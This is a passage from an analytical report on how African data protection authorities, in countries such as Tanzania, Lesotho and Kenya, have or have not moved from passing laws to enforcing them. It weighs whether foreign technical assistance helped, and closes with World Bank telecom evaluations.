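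It is hard to say what ITU's help contributed. Requests for help tended to come late in the projects, so the help may well have arrived after the Act. A second text, Parliament of Lesotho's *Data Protection Act, 2013* (2013), has the same statement of purpose and a blank where the Act's number should be. It looks like a bill to replace the first law, and its date would fit the ITU project, though nothing confirms the link. If the bill and the project are connected, the help went into rewriting a law that the government was not using.

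Lesotho has kept accepting obligations. In spring 2026 it ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, according to Tech Hive Advisory. Cenfri says the treaty sets binding minimum standards for national law, and cites Lesotho as a country that has adopted a European-style framework without the means to run it. Lesotho fits the mimicry argument better than any other country in the group. Nobody in government appears to oppose the commission in principle, and the ministry's own lawyer wants it, but the government has faced few consequences for leaving it unappointed.

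A possible remedy is to give the work to existing regulators. Cenfri recommends this for financial data, because many African financial regulators supervised how banks handled customers' records before their countries had a general data protection law. A regulator in Lesotho could then issue orders without waiting for a new institution to be set up.

### Tanzania and two Instagram cases

Tanzania's law came more than ten years after Lesotho's but has already produced more results. Parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Act in November 2022, the president signed it in December, and it came into force on 1 May 2023 (Said 2026, *As Tanzania goes digital, who protects your privacy?*). The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) was established the same day, and the president officially launched it on 3 April 2024.

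The first known order followed on 10 July 2025. According to a summary by MZIZI Africa, which collects data protection rulings, a company called Mi Casa had posted pictures and videos of a drunk man on its Instagram account and failed to delete them as promised. The man's employer, a law office, suspended him over the posts in August 2024 and took him back three weeks later. He asked the commission for 400 million shillings. It awarded him 20 million, about $8,000, and ordered the company to delete all the pictures and videos.

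Mi Casa never replied to the complaint, but the commission's rules allowed a decision without the company's response. Although the posts dated from before the law took effect, the commission treated them as a breach that continued for as long as they stayed online. Without that reasoning, a company could have kept all its old material online.

On 19 August 2025 the commission ruled against a woman who sold baby goods online and had used pictures of a stranger's newborn in a post that was shared more than 1,100 times. It ordered her to pay the mother 20 million shillings, pay a fine of 5 million and remove the pictures within 14 days. FB Attorneys' *Instagram Photo Triggers Payment of Fine* (2025) calls this the first decision of its kind in Tanzania, though the July order came earlier. WeeTracker attributes the fine to the High Court and describes the seller as a company, so anyone counting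 African enforcement from press reports could easily misclassify the case.

None of these accounts mentions payment, so it is unknown whether Tanzania has reached step five. Mi Casa did not answer the complaint, which is a reason to doubt that it paid promptly. Tanzania is clearly not at step six, because the two offenders were a company that ignored its regulator and a person selling nappies. The law allows fines of up to 5 billion shillings (about $2 million) for a company, according to Clyde & Co's *What Does Consent Look Like Under the Tanzania Personal Data Protection Laws?* (2025). The commission has not published a fine close to that amount.

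The commission's dealings with large companies have been friendlier. In November 2026 its head, Emmanuel Mkilia, received the managing director of Airtel Tanzania, one of the country's big phone companies, and praised the firm's commitment to protecting customers' information. *PDPC commends Airtel for strengthening data protection* (Lwanji, 2026) reports that Airtel's director thanked the commission for training the company's staff. Airtel may have deserved the praise, but the commission may also find large firms more useful as partners than as targets. Only the case list can distinguish between these explanations.

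That list may soon grow. After the April registration deadline, Mkilia said that the commission had begun acting against organisations that had missed it (Daily News, *PDPC warns unregistered data handlers of sanctions*). Inspectors were due to start visiting workplaces from 31 August. In The Citizen's *Data protection regulator begins compliance crackdown* (2026), Mkilia says that earlier checks had found organisations sending personal data abroad without following the rules and giving false details at registration. Organisations could face directives, warning letters and fines. Small online sellers are unlikely to send data abroad, so these inspections could bring the first cases against larger organisations.

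The courts have meanwhile weakened the law. The Act bans collecting personal data by "unlawful means" but does not define the phrase. On 8 May 2024 the High Court held that this was too vague for a rule that carries criminal penalties, and gave the legislature a year to fix it. Ambrock's *Data Protection in Tanzania's Digital Jungle* explains that the year passed without an amendment, so under the judgment the provision no longer applies. This did not stop the commission's two known orders, both issued after the deadline, because they concerned publication without consent and a refusal to delete data. It would matter in a case about how a bank or phone company collects data.

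The commission also has a financial reason to start with registration. Every organisation and individual that handles personal data must register, with no exemption for small ones, and pay between €32 and €322 a year depending on size. Said puts the number of registered organisations above 14,400 in May 2026. If all of them pay, the fees bring in between about €460,000 and €4.6 million a year. That could fund a real inspectorate, but it could also support the agency comfortably without one.

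Tanzania's progress is hard to credit to the ITU project because the country has also had help from the EU, which is much closer in time to the orders. Ambrock, who works for Hamburg's data protection authority, is a junior leader of a current EU project that pairs European officials with Tanzanian ones.

### Three authorities that register and train

Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe have reached step three and, as far as is known, stopped there for now.

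Zimbabwe's 2021 Act placed the data protection authority inside POTRAZ, the telecom regulator, which is part of a ministry, according to the Council of Europe. POTRAZ's director for data protection, Tsitsi Mariwo, said in 2026 that it had used "a carrot" for three years. In that time it trained nearly 1,200 data protection officers, the employees who are supposed to keep an organisation within the law (Mhlanga, *POTRAZ plots crackdown on firms*). By December 2025 it had licensed 880 organisations (Zhakata, *POTRAZ cracks down on data protection compliance*). Many more probably need a licence, because the rules cover almost any organisation that handles the data of 50 or more people.

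Zimbabwe's penalties may explain part of the delay. A chief executive can go to prison for up to seven years, but the regulator still can't impose administrative sanctions, such as fines, by itself. Mariwo says it is seeking that power. For now, it would have to start a criminal case to punish a clinic for a careless spreadsheet. It can issue warnings and directives. A binding directive would take Zimbabwe to step four, but none is known.

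Critics also say the licence scheme exists to raise money. CITE's *POTRAZ data licence fees slammed as costly burden on businesses and consumers* reports that a small organisation pays $50 a year for a licence and $1,280 to certify its own data protection officer. A church with fifty members would pay almost $27 a member in the first year, unless it shared an outside officer. POTRAZ has announced compulsory inspections from 1 September 2026, and its choice of whom to inspect first will be good evidence of the scheme's purpose.

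Rwanda's law, unlike Zimbabwe's, provides for administrative fines, according to DataGuidance. The government published the law on 15 October 2021, and the National Cyber Security Authority opened a data protection office the following March, according to PwC. Companies had until 15 October 2023 to prepare, as PKF's *Data Protection in Rwanda 2023* (2023) explains. More than two years after that date, the office was still holding workshops on the draft regulation to implement the law. Registrations have nevertheless surged. PwC's *Why data protection in Rwanda goes beyond registration* (2026) says that most organisations now have a certificate but warns that holding one is different from complying.

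In Zambia the delay came earlier, in setting up the commissioner's office. The *Data Protection Act, 2021* (2021) dates from 24 March of that year and took effect on 1 April, according to KPMG Zambia (2025). Lawyers at the firm Bowmans described the office as fully operational only in April 2025, in comments to IT News Africa (2025), and expected enforcement to follow "in due course". *Data Protection Act faces enforcement hurdles* (Chikele) reports that the commissioner, Likando Luywa, has since described registration as the first step towards oversight and said that weak internal systems and low awareness hold compliance back. Failure to register can bring a fine of about $7,200 or up to five years in prison, but no enforcement case under the Act is known.

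Governments that gave the job to an existing agency seem to have reached step three faster. Rwanda and Zimbabwe chose agencies that already had offices, staff and a budget, and Rwanda's data protection office opened five months after the law. Zambia created a new office and took up to four years. Lesotho planned a new commission but has none. But Tanzania, the only country to issue a known order, also created a new commission, which launched eleven months after the law came into force. Using an existing agency may therefore save years but still leave the authority without a reason to punish anyone, particularly if it answers to a ministry that holds a lot of personal data. Five countries are too few to settle this, but a programme can influence the choice while the bill is still a draft.

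### Namibia and Liberia are still drafting

Namibia has been close to tabling its data protection bill for years. The government removed a section on people's rights over their data from a version of the bill in 2020, and critics objected again to the 2023 version (Windhoek Express, *Data protection bill returns to parliament*). In August 2025 the minister promised to table the bill the next month (NAMPA, *Data Protection Bill to be tabled in September*, 2025). According to the 2026/27 budget papers, a cabinet committee had cleared the bill, but it was back with the justice ministry for further review (Kaira, *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament*). Ambrock leaves Namibia off a list of African countries without a law, apparently by mistake.

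Liberian officials approved a national data policy in spring 2026. Tech Hive Advisory expects both countries to finish or advance their laws soon. ITU listed Liberia as one stage from completion in 2013, so the new policy suggests that the old draft was no longer under consideration.

### Shares and delays

Five of the seven African countries have passed a law and brought it into force. Four have a working authority, and one is known to have issued a binding order. No order in any of the seven is known to have been paid or obeyed, and none of the countries has reached step six.

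These shares are uncertain. If Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe had each issued one unpublished order, the share at step four would be 57%. Including the Caribbean countries would put it between one in twelve, if none of them has issued an order, and six in twelve, if all have. The share that passed a law would be between five and ten in twelve. Even with perfect information about the seven countries, one success in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 58%, at 95% confidence.

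The median country passed its law about eight years after October 2013, when ITU published its scores. Of the seven countries, Lesotho already had a law, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe passed theirs in 2021, Tanzania followed in 2022, and two still have none. From the same date, the median time to a working authority is between ten and a half and eleven and a half years, depending on exactly when the Zambian office became active. The median time to a first order is more than thirteen years, because most of the countries have not issued one.

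The test proposed earlier for the delay argument was that four in five countries reach step four by the fifteenth year. Counting from 2013, that deadline falls in October 2028. Six of the seven countries would need to have reached step four by then, which will almost certainly not happen, because five more would have to do so in under two years, including at least one that now has no law.

Supporters of the delay argument can reply that the clock should start when a law comes into force, since nobody can enforce a bill. Counted that way, the record looks much better for them. At the illustrative 10% yearly chance of a first sanction used earlier, the five laws should have produced two or three sanctions by now, and they have produced one. A result that low would happen by chance about one time in five. Most of the shortfall comes from Lesotho. The other four laws are between three and six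 years old and should have produced one or two sanctions at that rate, so Tanzania's single sanction is about what one would expect from the group. These four laws will be old enough for a real test of the argument in the early 2030s. Lesotho is already close to failing that test, because its law turns fifteen in February 2027 and has produced no sanctions.

Moving the starting date still leaves the earlier wait unexplained, though, and the programme was meant to shorten that wait. Consultants had finished a draft in each country by 2013, but four governments passed their laws between March 2021 and November 2022. A long gap followed by a cluster suggests a common cause in the later period, and the obvious candidate is the GDPR, adopted in 2016. Ambrock, like Cenfri, describes it as the pattern for recent African laws, and counts Tanzania's Act among those that took over its principles and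 structure. A 2013 draft cannot have been the source of anything parliament took from the GDPR. It may still have helped by leaving behind a few officials who understood the subject, but that benefit would be very difficult to measure.

### Countries that went without the help

African countries that got help have not done better than the rest of the continent. Africa has about 45 data protection laws and 39 working authorities. Five of the seven assisted countries (71%) have a law, compared with about 40 of the other 47 states (85%). Four of the seven (57%) have a working authority, compared with 35 of the other 47 (about 74%). Each gap amounts to about one country among the seven, so the figures are not evidence that help did harm, but there is no sign of an advantage either.

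Individual cases look much the same. The Republic of Congo passed a law in October 2019 and inaugurated its commission in January 2026 (Onyeagoro, 2026, *Congo Launches Commission to Strengthen Personal Data Protection and Digital Governance*), a longer wait than Zambia's. Ethiopia's parliament approved its law in April 2024 (Biometric Update, *Ethiopia parliament okays data protection legislation as digital ID efforts ramp up*). Botswana's Act came into force in January 2025 after a grace period of years, and the new commissioner has promised to be firm with lenders and other non-bank financial firms (Mmegi, *New Data Commission tightens compliance oversight*). Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda, which did not get ITU's in-country help, have all punished offenders.

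A closer comparison group is countries that received in-country help from the same African project on other subjects. Eswatini had help with universal service, which means extending phone networks to poor and remote areas. Its data protection authority is now active and has set the deadline for data maps mentioned earlier. The Gambia had help with universal service and undersea cables, and its parliament has since passed its first data protection law, according to The Voice's *Gambia Passes First-Ever Personal Data Protection and Privacy Law*. The National Assembly of The Gambia's website now lists the *Data Protection and Privacy Bill, 2024* (2024) as assented. Burundi had help with the terms on which phone companies connect to one another, and its National Assembly adopted a data protection law in January 2026. All three countries are ahead of Namibia and Liberia but behind Tanzania.

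In the Caribbean, the equivalent group would be Grenada, Haiti, and Trinidad and Tobago, which received HIPCAR help on other subjects. The five countries they would be compared with have no known scores, so that comparison can't be made yet.

The African comparison has several flaws, which bias it in different directions. Governments received in-country help because they asked for it. ITU's *Republic of Niger* reports this for Niger, and Bazzanella's slides describe the Caribbean version as open to every interested government. Governments that ask are probably keener than others, which should have made the assisted group look good. But a government may also ask because it has few lawyers able to draft such a bill, while Kenya or Nigeria can do the work alone, and that would make the assisted group look bad. Because the offer was open to all, there are no rejected applicants. They would have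 made the best comparison, since they would have been as keen and as short of lawyers as the assisted governments but without the help.

The comparison countries also had some support. All 43 countries in the African project could use the regional model laws, whether or not a consultant came to adapt them. Côte d'Ivoire and Niger had help with a package of West African regional acts that ITU's table does not break down, so some of it may have covered personal data. The comparison can therefore show only what the visiting experts added to the model laws, not what the laws themselves achieved. If a model law influenced every government in a region equally, assisted and unassisted countries would act at similar times, which roughly matches the dates. The same would happen if nobody used the models and every government later copied the GDPR.

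The group is also small, so one more law among the seven countries would raise the assisted share from 71% to 86% and close the gap with the rest of Africa. Even an excellent programme, one that raised a country's chance of reaching step four from 10% to 30%, would produce at most one success among seven countries about a third of the time. The record therefore cannot rule out an effect of that size, but it does rule out the expectation that a finished draft, a validation workshop and some training will usually lead to enforcement within ten years, since no country in the African group managed it.

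## Data protection authorities that enforce, and against whom

The African data protection authorities best known for punishing offenders are in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and South Africa. None of the four countries got ITU's in-country help with a data protection law, so their records may show what else can make a regulator act. Most of the firm numbers come from Kenya, which publishes far more than the others.

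### Forty-five laws and 39 "operational" authorities

Counts of African data protection laws differ mostly because they were made at different times. The digital rights group Paradigm Initiative found 32 before Nigeria passed its 2023 Act, according to Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report*. Juma and Faturoti (2025), in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, put the total at 36 in January 2024, and IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, later counted 39. Raji (2026), in *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa*, gives 44 for December 2025. Yellow Card counted 45 in April 2026, in a figure published by WeeTracker. The law that Burundi's National Assembly adopted in January 2026 could explain the increase from 44 to 45. Some counts also cover 55 countries and others 54, because the African Union includes Western Sahara and the United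 Nations does not.

The number of authorities is harder to interpret. Yellow Card describes 39 as "fully operational", while IAPP's earlier figure of 33 covers every country that had "established or designated" an authority, which a parliament can do on paper. The shares are almost the same, at 39 of 45 countries (87%) and 33 of 39 (85%), although fewer should pass if "operational" is the stricter test. Either nearly all the authorities that existed only on paper started work within about two years, or the two phrases mean much the same. At best, "operational" probably means step three of the enforcement ladder.

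Far fewer have reached step four. Besides the four countries above and Tanzania, Angola's authority fined the phone company Africell $150,000 in 2023 for processing data without prior authorisation, and Côte d'Ivoire's gave a hotel one month to delete a man's personal data from its website. In total, at least seven of the 39 authorities (18%) have reached step four. Tanzania is the only one of the seven African countries that had in-country help with a data protection law to be among them (14%), compared with six of the 47 countries that had no such help (13%). The true numbers are probably higher, because most African authorities have kept their cases out of public view, as Paradigm Initiative complained.

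### From complaint to payment in Kenya

ODPC, Kenya's data protection authority, opened in November 2020. Its budget for the financial year to June 2025 was 860.3 million shillings, about $6.7 million, according to the audited accounts in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. The auditors note that two employees make up about 2% of the workforce, which implies a staff of roughly 80 to 130. ODPC's plan for 2025 to 2029 would cost 12.6 billion shillings, according to The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*. That is about three times its current budget for each year of the plan.

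That year the office received 2,071 complaints and resolved 1,988 of them. It issued 101 determinations, 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices, so about one complaint in 300 led to a fine. A table in the same document lists 16 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices instead. The figure of 20 cannot be right for a single year, because ODPC had issued only 20 penalty notices in total by January 2026, at least four of them in 2022 and 2023.

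Only 52 of the 7,497 complaints that ODPC had resolved by May 2025 went through formal mediation, so it accounts for very few of the other closed files. Even 52 may be too high. Ndungu (2025), in *Unauthorised marketing, consent violations top ODPC 2024 Determinations report*, found her own complaint against a credit company among the office's examples of mediation and doubted that it belonged there. More of the files were probably closed because the complaints never became cases. Staff first check whether a complaint falls within the office's powers, and Juma and Faturoti mention one period in which ODPC received more than 1,000 complaints and formally admitted 555.

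Kenya's weakest step in enforcement is collecting fines. According to ODPC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), the office issued its first penalty notice in December 2022, against Oppo Kenya, the local arm of a Chinese phone maker. The company had used someone's photo on Instagram without consent and then failed to comply with an enforcement notice, so ODPC fined it the maximum of 5 million shillings. In September 2023 the office fined a school 4.5 million, a digital lender 2.975 million and a third organisation 1.9 million. Yet the accounts for the year that includes those September fines show no income from fines, and the next year's show 754,454 shillings, about $5,800. Appeals, late payment or payments into another government account could explain some of the gap. Over the same two years the office spent 47 million shillings on lawyers.

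Juma and Faturoti write that fines contribute significantly to the finances of the Kenyan and Nigerian regulators, but the accounts show that fines brought in less than 0.1% of the budget of Kenya's regulator, the ODPC, in 2024/25.

Compensation orders have become the office's main way of making offenders pay. It had issued 103 by March 2025, according to Sacco Review's *ODPC urges public to report personal data misuse cases*, and 184 by January 2026, when it had issued only 20 penalty notices. The money goes to the complainants, so it would not appear in ODPC's accounts, and how much they have received is unknown.

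A court has put these orders in doubt. ODPC had awarded 1.25 million shillings against a clinic, Nutrihealth, over a security camera in an examination room. The High Court set the award aside because the clinic had not had a proper hearing, and the complaint returns to ODPC in January 2027, though the order about the camera still stands (Rijo 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*). The judge also remarked that the Data Protection Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages. If other judges agree, any company facing a compensation order will be able to challenge it on that ground. Separately, a furniture company is challenging a sanction of 250,000 shillings for unwanted marketing messages (Bwana, *Furniture firm challenges Sh250,000 fine over unsolicited marketing messages*).

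### Nigeria, Uganda and South Africa

Nigeria's regulator had a weak legal basis until 2023. It relied on a regulation that the government's information technology agency had issued without an Act of parliament, and powerful companies disputed that it bound them. The 2023 Act created the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC). Juma and Faturoti report that fines on banks and other institutions that year came to more than 350 million naira, but they found little detail on individual cases. There are no public totals for Nigeria comparable to Kenya's, so the share of complaints that ends in a sanction and the amount collected in fines are unknown.

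One case that Juma and Faturoti reconstructed shows how an offender can evade enforcement. After a borrower missed a repayment, the lender threatened to embarrass him publicly, accessed his phone and sent his private information to other people. When NDPC called the company to a meeting, it denied being a lender or having any link to the phone numbers that had contacted him.

Nigeria's law allows much larger fines than Kenya's. Kenya's maximum is 5 million shillings or 1% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. Nigeria's maximum, for organisations that the law classes as being of major importance, is 10 million naira or 2% of yearly revenue, whichever is higher. A company with sales of 50 billion shillings could be fined at most 5 million shillings under the Kenyan rule, or 0.01% of sales, but 1 billion under the Nigerian one. The Kenyan maximum also takes a larger share of sales from small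 companies than from large ones, since a company with sales of 100 million shillings could be fined 1%. NDPC fined MultiChoice, a pay-television company, $500,000 for what it called "patently intrusive" privacy violations, WeeTracker reports. That is more than twelve times the most that ODPC can impose.

Uganda had a law but no authority when Paradigm Initiative made its count. In July 2025 the loan company director mentioned earlier became the first person in the country to be criminally convicted of a data protection offence. WeeTracker reports that he was jailed for using personal data without consent, but does not mention his failure to register. Prosecutors can prove failure to register by checking the register, so registration rules may be useful against companies whose other misconduct is harder to document. Uganda's complaint numbers, budget and staffing are unknown.

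South Africa's well-funded Information Regulator issued only one infringement notice in 2023, a $279,000 fine against the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development. It was the largest of the 2023 fines that Juma and Faturoti list individually. Fining the justice ministry took some independence, but a fine on a ministry has a weakness as a deterrent, because taxpayers pay it and the officials responsible may lose nothing.

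### Sanctions by type of target

The table groups the named sanctions by recipient. MultiChoice and Oppo Kenya have foreign parents, but it lists them as large firms with local operations because a regulator can reach their offices and bank accounts.

| Target | Known sanctions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Small local organisations and their owners | Kenya: a digital lender and a school (2023), a clinic. Uganda: director of a digital lender (2025) | Uganda: prison. Kenya: the clinic's award goes back for a new hearing, other payments unknown |
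| Large firms with local operations | Kenya: Oppo Kenya (2022), unnamed banks, energy and telecom firms. Nigeria: banks (2023), MultiChoice. Angola: Africell (2023) | Payment unknown |
| State bodies | South Africa: justice department (2023) | Payment unknown |
| Foreign platforms | Kenya: Worldcoin (2023). Nigeria: Meta | Worldcoin: court-ordered deletion of data. Meta: settlement |

Kenya's first fine fell on the local arm of a multinational and South Africa's on a ministry, although the delay view predicted that authorities would begin with small offenders and move on to large ones. Kenya's authority fined small lenders later, once people had started to complain about them. A new regulator may have good reasons to choose a well-known target first, since the publicity reaches other companies.

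The table has the fewest entries for state bodies. Kenya's ODPC inspected 31 public bodies in 2024/25 and only 15 private ones, missing its target of 20 private inspections because some companies could not afford the accredited auditors who carry them out. But the named Kenyan penalties are all against private organisations. Juma and Faturoti point out that both Kenya and Nigeria exempt processing for national security, and that ministers in both countries can issue directives to the regulator, though they still rate ODPC as fairly independent. One fine against a state body in South Africa is too little to show that African authorities can regularly discipline their own governments. This lack of evidence matters most to critics who fear that governments will use new powers only on others.

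Press reports are most misleading about enforcement against foreign platforms. Raji's summary gives "Nigeria fined Meta USD220 million" as an example of data protection enforcement, but Nigeria's competition regulator, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, imposed that penalty in 2024. In a separate case, NDPC ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million in February 2025, and that case later ended in the settlement whose terms have since caused complaints. Crediting NDPC with the competition regulator's penalty would make its largest known fine look nearly seven times as big as it was. Still, the $220 million penalty is the most striking sanction any African regulator has imposed on a technology company. An agency with general powers over markets imposed it, which supports Cenfri's suggestion that governments give some of this work to existing regulators.

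Kenya's action against Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give them a digital identity, was more clearly the data regulator's own. ODPC suspended Worldcoin's operations in 2023. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law group, and others took the matter to the High Court, which ruled in May 2025 and ordered data deleted. ODPC supervised the deletion. Raji's study of 20 African laws found that many apply to companies outside the country, but enforcing them against those companies is difficult. Kenya's first data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said in allAfrica's *Kassait* (2026) that negotiations with international technology companies are "always lopsided" for a country that relies on foreign infrastructure.

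On this evidence, Kenya has reached step five, and probably step six if Worldcoin counts as a powerful firm. Nigeria has repeatedly acted against powerful firms, but it stays at step four without evidence of payment. Uganda is at step five if the director served the sentence. South Africa is at step four, although it pursued the most powerful target.

### Foreign help came early or late

Kenya did have outside help, but its timing means it can't explain the first cases. In 2009 the ministry responsible for technology drafted a data protection bill, which fell short of the regional guidelines on internet law that the East African Community adopted soon afterwards with support from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Later bills failed until 2018, and the Act followed in 2019. There was a similarly long gap between ITU's drafts and the laws that followed them elsewhere.

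By contrast, ODPC was drawing up plans for a new data management system under a World Bank project in 2024/25, at least a year and a half after it fined Oppo. Its accounts for that year show 6.1 million shillings in cash from foreign and private donors, or 0.7% of its income, all for an annual privacy conference. Short courses and contacts with foreign regulators may have helped before 2022 without appearing in the accounts. Kassait values such help, and in ODPC's *NADPA AGM Conference in Côte d'Ivoire* (2026) she asks Africa's data authorities for more capacity building and closer cooperation on enforcement. It is unclear whether foreign help reached the Nigerian, Ugandan and South African regulators before or after their first cases.

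### Registration fees pay for little enforcement

Registration gives a new authority income and a list of organisations to supervise. CybAfriqué's *Your data commission is looking for you* points out that no company registry could supply that list, and that where few people know their rights, an authority that waits for complaints has effectively paused enforcement. The EU once had a similar registration system but dropped it in favour of organisations' own records and the threat of heavy penalties.

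Fee income probably doesn't drive enforcement in Kenya. Registration brought in about 56 million shillings in 2024/25, or 6.5% of ODPC's budget, and the Treasury supplied nearly all the rest. ODPC does chase registrations, and in August 2026 it gave organisations with expired certificates 14 days to renew them, according to Capital FM's *ODPC gives data handlers 14 days to renew expired certificates* (2026). But investigations and lawyers cost the office 67 million shillings in 2024/25, excluding investigators' salaries. That was nearly ninety times what it collected in fines, so if ODPC only wanted money, it would have little reason to do more than register companies.

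Kenya's record therefore supports Laffont's argument that enforcement depends on a government's willingness to pay for it. Even there, politicians seem to prefer funding awareness work over enforcement. The only budget increase ODPC received during the year, 42 million shillings, was for awareness. The office spent 149 million on advertising, printing and publicity, three and a half times what it spent on investigations and enforcement, again excluding salaries.

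Nigeria's commission has less secure funding and imposes bigger fines. It gets money through other regulators, and Juma and Faturoti think this could give those regulators influence over it. IAPP mentions a lawsuit against the government for failing to fund the commission. Secure funding probably helps a regulator handle thousands of complaints, but the Nigerian cases suggest that it can impose a few large fines with much less.

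### Angry borrowers bring cases

Three of the four countries have had privacy problems with lending apps. Of the 555 complaints that Kenya's ODPC formally admitted in the period Juma and Faturoti describe, 54% concerned digital lenders, and the office responded with at least three penalty notices, five enforcement notices and an audit of 40 lenders. Nigeria had more than 400 reported privacy breaches involving lending platforms, and Uganda's first conviction was of a lender.

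These cases are unusually easy for a new authority. A lender that threatens a borrower, or phones the borrower's relatives, makes its victims angry and leaves the evidence on their phones. People who complained about one Kenyan lender, Mulla Pride, said they received many calls and messages demanding repayment of loans that strangers had taken out. Such victims can complain without knowing much about data protection law. The volume of complaints in Kenya qualifies CybAfriqué's warning, because people will complain when the harm is obvious enough.

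But not all enforcement involves lenders. Kenya's first fine, like both of Tanzania's known orders, was for an Instagram photo. In both the lending and photo cases, the victims could see for themselves what had happened. A bank that secretly sells its customers' records, or a ministry that links databases without permission, may never receive a complaint. Public anger can therefore get an authority to start enforcing and keep it busy, but it also steers the authority towards small, visible offences. To find hidden offences, the authority has to investigate on its own initiative, and Kenya's ODPC opened and finished only 13 such investigations in 2024/25.

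### EU recognition rewards a working regulator

The European Commission can issue an adequacy decision, which declares that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. European companies may then send data there without special contracts or other safeguards. Unlike most incentives to pass a data protection law, an adequacy decision depends partly on what happens after the law passes, because the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the country has an independent regulator that works effectively.

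Kenya has come closer to an adequacy arrangement with the EU than any other African country. On 16 November 2026, Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for data protection, and Kassait described progress towards a mutual arrangement, which would be the EU's first with an African country (McGrath and Kassait, 2026, *Joint press statement*). Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) reports that the two welcomed the end of negotiations, though the arrangement was not yet in place. ODPC had listed adequacy among its targets for 2024/25.

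It is hard to tell whether the hope of EU recognition led Kenya to enforce or enforcement earned it the negotiations. The prospect of recognition cannot be necessary for enforcement, since Nigeria, Uganda, South Africa and Tanzania have all issued sanctions without any such deal. It may still motivate other countries now that they can see Kenya close to getting it. If so, authorities that want recognition are likely to publish more cases over the next few years. Treaty ratification has been a much weaker signal of enforcement. Kassait named ratifying the Malabo Convention among the tasks she was leaving unfinished in Kenya, while Lesotho has ratified it but has no data protection commission.

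### One commissioner or the office

Some of Kenya's record may be due to Kassait personally. She inherited no office, and she recalled that some institutions answered her first letters by asking, "Who are you?" She came from the electoral commission, where her posts included director of voter education, according to Capital FM's *PSC Begins Search for New Data Protection Commissioner* (2026). That background fits an office that spends heavily on public awareness. Her six-year term could not be renewed, so she never had to please a president to get a second one. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the record came from her commitment and how much from the rules that protected her.

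The change of commissioner should help show how much enforcement depended on Kassait. The National Assembly must first vet Lydia Chelagat, the nominee to succeed her (Ngugi, 2026, *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya's Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*). If Chelagat takes over with a similar budget, the same law and the same flow of complaints, a sharp fall in sanctions would suggest that Kassait mattered a great deal, and a steady rate would suggest that the office now works without her. Enforcement notices will be the best measure, because the High Court ruling could reduce compensation orders whoever is in charge, and seven penalty notices a year are too few to show a trend.

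## Telecom regulators trained with World Bank support

Governments have been setting up telecom regulators with foreign help since the 1990s, well before ITU consultants adapted model telecom and data protection laws for individual countries. The World Bank was the largest multilateral lender to the sector in Africa. If enforcement develops with time, it should be easiest to find among these regulators.

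The telecom record is better than the data protection one, but the World Bank's own evaluation cannot show how much of the improvement the Bank's help caused. Two Pacific projects give clearer evidence. One paid the running costs of a new regulator in Solomon Islands, which soon acted against an operator that had missed its targets. The other offered courses and advice to regulators across the region, and the Bank rated it unsatisfactory.

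### Advice that staff rated themselves

The World Bank completed 410 advisory and analytic products on information technology in 91 countries in fiscal years 2003 to 2010, at a cost of $45 million, according to its Independent Evaluation Group's 2011 report *Capturing Technology for Development*. The products were studies, policy advice, training and technical assistance, in which experts work alongside officials. Four in ten aimed to build the capacity of telecom regulators and similar bodies. The average product cost $111,000, about enough to pay a consultant for several months.

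Staff who did this work rated 82% of it as fully or largely meeting its objectives, but the ratings covered only studies and technical assistance for which staff had filled in a completion form. By the evaluators' percentages, about 200 of the 410 products have a recorded success. Nobody systematically went back to the client governments later to see what had changed. Adam, Esselaar and colleagues wrote *Regulatory Gap Analysis* for donors who felt they knew too little about how such programmes affected policy and regulation.

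The evaluators also reviewed a sample of the Bank's loans themselves, applying a stricter standard, and found that 60% of those supporting telecom reform achieved the expected results. The success rate was highest, at 71%, for budget-support loans, which the Bank pays to a government that has carried out agreed reforms. It was 50% for loans for specific projects. Success was more common with easier goals, such as separating the regulator from the ministry that makes policy. Separation takes a country only to step three of the enforcement ladder, and the ratings do not show whether the new regulator then used its powers.

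The 57 budget-support loans that touched on telecoms contained 34 telecom conditions, which governments had to meet before the Bank approved the money, and 82 telecom benchmarks, which they could miss without penalty. Loans that treated telecom reform only as a benchmark did worse. The evaluators thought that officials, and the Bank itself, lost sight of these reforms. This fits the argument that incentives matter more than skill, since the Bank gave advice in both cases.

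### A sector that was booming anyway

In *Evaluating the World Bank's ICT activities*, David McKenzie, an economist in the Bank's research department, called the evaluation a useful survey of what the Bank had done. But he objected that it could show little about impact, because almost none of it considered what would have happened without the Bank.

His main example was Armenia, where the Bank supported a new telecom law in 2005 and the licensing of more operators. Mobile subscriptions rose from 10 per 100 people in 2005 to 85 in 2009, which the evaluators attributed to the reforms. But phone use was rising quickly almost everywhere in those years, and by 2010 developing countries as a whole had 68 subscriptions per 100 people.

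Suppose a similar country without the Bank's support went from 10 subscriptions per 100 people to 70 over the same four years. A before-and-after comparison would attribute 75 additional subscriptions per 100 people to Armenia's reforms, but a comparison of the two countries would attribute only 15. Even 15 may be too high if Armenia's government was also more eager to reform.

The evaluation itself contains a good example of the problem. In 2006 the Bank approved a $15.7 million scheme to bring phone and internet services to rural Guatemala. Approvals and a change of government delayed it so long that private companies reached the area first, and the government cancelled the scheme. In the meantime, mobile subscriptions in Guatemala grew from 8 million to 18 million. If the scheme had started on time, a before-and-after comparison would have made it look like a triumph. (The Bank's private-sector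 arm had also lent to a Guatemalan mobile operator, so this was not a country entirely without help.)

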